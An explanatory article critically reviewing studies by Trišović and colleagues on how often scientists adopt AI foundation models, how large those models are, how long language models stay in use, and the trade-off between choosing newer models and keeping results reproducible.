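Their software finds the sentences in which a paper cites a model and sends each one to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as part of a three-sentence extract. The team prompts GPT-4.1-mini to pretend to be the paper's author and asks how far "you" used the cited model. They also tried open-weight models and gave GPT-4 models the whole paper, but GPT-4.1-mini with three-sentence extracts worked best. They count a paper as an adopter if at least one of its sentences shows use or customization.

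This rule is more likely to misclassify papers that mention a model often. In the team's hand-checked sample, GPT-4.1-mini mistook 4.6% of background sentences for adoption. If its errors are independent, a paper that cites a model ten times only as background has a 38% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter.

The team corrects for this with Bayes' theorem. For papers with a given number of citing sentences, they estimate the share of false adopters as:

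P(false) = P(false | one flag) × P(one flag) ÷ P(one flag | false)

Here "one flag" means GPT-4.1-mini marked exactly one sentence as adoption. The researchers checked by hand how often a single flag was wrong, counted how many papers had one, and calculated the last term from the error rates. They labelled only 20 sentences for each combination of flag type and paper length, so the correction is rough.

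They do not correct for adopters that the software misses, arguing that these matter little and using a 5% miss rate as an example. But Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, reports that the same method caught only 57.6% of adoption sentences in a hand-labelled sample. Adopting papers contain about three such sentences on average, so the software still finds many of these papers, but it could easily miss a paper with only one. The true level of adoption is probably higher than the published figure.

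### How many papers adopt a model?

The team posted the adoption paper in November 2025, then revised it, changing most of the main numbers, and renamed it *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | 1,942 | 1,629 |
| Papers citing them | 268,694 | 522,248 |
| Adoption, as a share of all publications | 0.03% (2015) to 1.4% (2024) | 0.06% (2016) to 1.5% (2024) |
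| How far citation counts overstate adoption | 141% | 160% |

In the revised version, adoption grew by about 50% a year on average. Counting citations overstates adoption by 160%, because 260 papers cited a model for every 100 that adopted one. This is a good reason to distrust studies that treat citations or keywords as use. Earlier estimates of AI adoption in science ranged from 0.75% by 2025 to 5.3% already in 2021.

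Adoption varies widely by field. By 2024 it had reached 38% of publications in linguistics and 19% in computer science, but only 1.7% in biology and 0.5% in physics. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, accounts for 41% of adoption in biology. In medicine and engineering the most popular model is a version of ResNet.

The team can read only papers whose full text is freely available, so it weights those papers to represent the rest. If 300 papers cite a model in one year and the team has the text of 100, each counts as three. The main results exclude fields that need a weight of 15 or more, including political science, education and law. Readers can therefore learn little from the study about the social scientists whose code she tested at Harvard.

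Models that have no paper to cite are also a problem. In the first version, 386 of the 1,942 models had no linked publication, and some developers announce their models only in blog posts. If recent commercial models are more likely to lack a paper, scientists will appear to use older, smaller and more open models than they do.

A share of 1.5% is small compared with what scientists report about their own use of AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of specialized models. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Nearly half said they use some form of AI every day. The scientists surveyed reported saving almost seven hours a week, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Three Google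 researchers led the study, and Trišović is one of its 18 authors.

Both figures can be right, because the adoption study counts a model only if it matters enough to appear in the paper, usually as part of the method. A biologist's daily use of Gemini to edit her prose would not count. Such uses are common. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific use.

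### Are scientists' models too small?

Scientists tend to use small models. In the first version of the adoption paper, nearly half of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 100 million parameters, while nearly three-quarters of the models developers built that year had at least 1 billion.

The team's headline result on this gap changed a lot in the revision. In the first version, the median model built was 7.7 times larger than the median model adopted in 2013, and 26 times larger in 2024. This did not fit well with the paper's own text, according to which, until 2018, scientists typically used larger models than developers were building. The revised version compares means instead, and the average adopted model goes from 5.4 times larger than the average model built to 6.9 times smaller.

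The new headline matches the history better, because AlexNet, VGG and ResNet were large for their time and scientists kept using them while developers moved on. But it also puts the present gap at about a quarter of the earlier figure, so anyone who quotes the gap should say which version and average they mean.

The team also seems to have calculated the means by averaging the logarithms of model sizes, which stops a few giant models from dominating. In the revised table of fields, the average model in linguistics has 635 million parameters, yet a quarter of adoptions there involve models with about 7 billion or more. Those adoptions alone would push an ordinary average above 1.6 billion.

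A smaller model is not necessarily a worse choice. About half of the models on the team's list are language models, while vision models made up 65% of scientific adoption in the first version. A laboratory that counts cells in microscope images may gain nothing from a language model with 100 billion parameters. AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million, and replacing it with a chatbot would not help biologists. Comparing models built and adopted for the same kind of task would be a fairer test of whether science is falling behind.

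Trišović and colleagues offer "suggestive evidence" that larger models lead to better science. In the paper's first version, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a journal impact factor 2.3 points higher and 1.3 times as many citations. The revised regressions, which control for publication year and field, explain only about 9% and 14% of the variation in the two outcomes (r² = 0.094 and 0.136), and some of that may come from the controls.

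This is a correlation, and it has obvious alternative explanations. Rich laboratories can afford large models and also tend to publish in prominent journals. Papers that use larger models have more authors, who bring their own readers and citations. A paper that used GPT-4 in 2023 may have drawn attention because GPT-4 was new.

Another reason for doubt comes from *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science*, in which Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson (2026) found that American papers had more impact than Chinese ones even when the models were of similar size. Something other than model size must explain that difference, and it could also explain part of the general pattern.

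The same study found that the United States and China together made about 53% of all adoptions over the latest five years. The two countries were roughly level over the full period, but China was well ahead in 2024, in both customization and ordinary use. Its true lead may be bigger, since the database mainly covers publications in English. American scientists used larger models, which by 2024 were 2.2 times the size of those in Chinese papers.

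### How long a language model lasts

Trišović's single-author paper from April 2026 examines what happens to a model after scientists adopt it. It follows 62 large language models (LLMs) released from 2019 to 2023, such as GPT-2, RoBERTa and LLaMA, through the end of 2025. It draws on 108,514 papers that cite these models, of which 22,504 adopted one.

She defines two measures. Let u(τ) be the number of papers that adopt a model when it is τ years old.

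- Time to peak is the age at which adoption is highest: τ* = arg max u(τ).
- Lifespan is how long adoption stays at or above half of that peak: ℓ = τ⁺ − τ⁻, where τ⁻ and τ⁺ are the ages at which it rises above and falls below the halfway mark.

Suppose 20 papers adopt a model in its first year, then 60, 100, 70 and 40 in the next four. If the first count is at age zero, the model's time to peak is two years. Adoption passes 50 papers, half the peak, at about 0.75 years and drops below 50 at about 3.7, so the model's lifespan is just under three years. Both measures are relative to the model's own peak, so she can compare a niche model with a famous one.

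Real counts are noisy, so she fits a quadratic curve, u = a + bτ + cτ², to each model's yearly figures and calculates both measures from the curve. The peak is at τ = −b/2c. For fifty-seven models, the curve rose and then fell within the period she could observe.

She then regresses the logarithm of each measure on the model's release year. Each later release year is associated with a 27% shorter time to peak (the coefficient is −0.318, and 1 − e^(−0.318) ≈ 0.27). It is also associated with a 23% shorter lifespan, or 22% in one of her robustness tables.

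The paper also gives a peak for each year's models as a group, which allows a rough check. The group peak falls from 4.0 years for 2019 models to 1.5 years for 2023 models, a decline of about 22% a year (1 − (1.5/4.0)^(1/4)). Fitting a line to the logarithms of all five group peaks also gives 22%, so the choice of end points doesn't explain the difference from 27%.

The two figures differ because she calculates them differently. For a group peak, she fits one curve to all the data points from that year's models, while for the 27% she fits a separate curve to each model and leaves out those without a clear peak. Taking logarithms also gives extra weight to models that peaked very early. If the 2019 group peak had shrunk by 27% a year, it would have reached 1.1 years by 2023.

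### Could the decline be an artefact?

A model from 2023 had only three calendar years of data by the end of 2025, so it could not yet show a peak at age four. If she leaves out models that are still rising, the only recent ones left will be those that peaked early, and lifespans will seem to shrink even if they haven't.

Trišović answers this by dropping the newest models. When only models with at least three years of observation after release are included, which excludes the 2023 models, time to peak falls by 23.5% a year. With at least four years, it falls by 17.9%. She argues that if the effect were an artefact, it would have shrunk towards zero.

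Her reply helps, but the effect does lose a third of its size, and each later year's models still have one year less of data than the year before. The better defence is in her table of curve shapes. Of 21 models from 2023, only one was still rising at the end of 2025. If they had been following the slow climb of the 2019 models, most of them should have been. (The table adds up to 64 models, two more than her sample.)

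Even so, a few features of the data could exaggerate the decline. She includes only models with at least three years of observed adoption, so a 2023 model qualifies only if scientists adopted it in the year it came out, while a 2019 model can qualify even if adoption began later. Databases also take time to add new papers. If some papers from 2025 were missing when she took her data in February 2026, every model would seem to dip in its last year, which is one of only three data points for the 2023 models. A quadratic fits any three points exactly, so the curves for those models can't show how noisy the data are. She advises caution about the 2023 group for a similar reason.

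Newer language models probably peak sooner, but the rate is uncertain. The 18% figure is safer to quote than the 27% figure because it relies least on short records.

She also concludes that release year matters far more than a model's size, design or openness. The evidence on openness is very weak because only two of the 55 models in that comparison of peak times were closed, which is too few to show whether closed models last as long as open ones.

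Models can also remain in use after their adoption peaks. In 2025, six years after its release, GPT-2 still had 78% of its highest yearly adoption. Some old models may be so standard that researchers use them without citing them, which would make their measured lifespans too short. Trišović points out that this would make the decline in model lifespans look smaller than it is.

### Newer models or repeatable results?

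The revised adoption paper ends by urging scientists to use more AI and to choose newer and larger models. It treats the use of models that are three to six years old as a missed opportunity. In the lifespan paper, by contrast, Trišović worries that if scientists must keep moving to new models, they have to test their methods again each time, which is harder for poorer institutions and for the social sciences and humanities. She also worries that results become harder to reproduce.

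The two papers cover partly different models, because the adoption averages include old vision models that the lifespan paper leaves out. A psychologist choosing a language model this year still gets conflicting advice from them.

The conflict is greatest for closed models. In the first version of the adoption paper, use of closed models grew by 336% a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 20% for open ones, and much of the growth came from language models with more than 100 billion parameters. Scientists who choose the largest model will often be using one that the company can withdraw or, as she notes, change without telling anyone.

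The best way to combine her two positions is to use the strongest open-weight model that can do the task and archive a copy. This protects reproducibility, but large models are still expensive to run.

Openness has been a theme of this work from the start. Trisovic gave a talk for OpenForum Europe, *The AI Revolution in Science*, whose subtitle included "de-democratization" and "the vital role of open source". The talk was based on an early version of the dataset, which covered just over 1,000 models and almost 100,000 papers.

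Her own team faced the same trade-off. It used the closed GPT-4.1-mini to detect adoption, and an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify authors' institutions and determine which version of a model a paper cited.

The full adoption dataset is not yet public. The team says it will release the data and code after publishing the remaining studies that use them. Researchers often do this, but it is less open than her approach to the R study, whose data and code she deposited publicly. The paper includes the prompt and the correction method, but without the data, outsiders cannot work out why the numbers changed so much between versions.

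Microsoft, Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded both papers, and OpenAI provided research credits. The Sloan Foundation (2025) lists a $300,000 grant to MIT, with Trišović as the investigator, to map how scientists use AI, from basic machine learning to foundation models. The authors declare no competing interests. Microsoft and OpenAI would gain if scientists used larger models, which is one more reason to want the data behind the advice to use them.

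### Who gains from better algorithms?

Trišović had a smaller part in a study of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that let developers reach the same performance with less computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) credits her with advice, figure design and editing. Hans Gundlach led the project and ran the experiments.

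An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from a small language model to measure their effects, and found that together they made training less than ten times more efficient. The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing used.

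Their main result is that the benefit of an algorithm can depend on the scale at which developers use it. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain, mostly from the switch to transformers. Developers with large budgets therefore gained far more from the same ideas than small laboratories did, which is relevant to Trišović's concern about who can use AI.

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so small errors in the measured trend would become very large when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, already cites the result for efficiency gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest.
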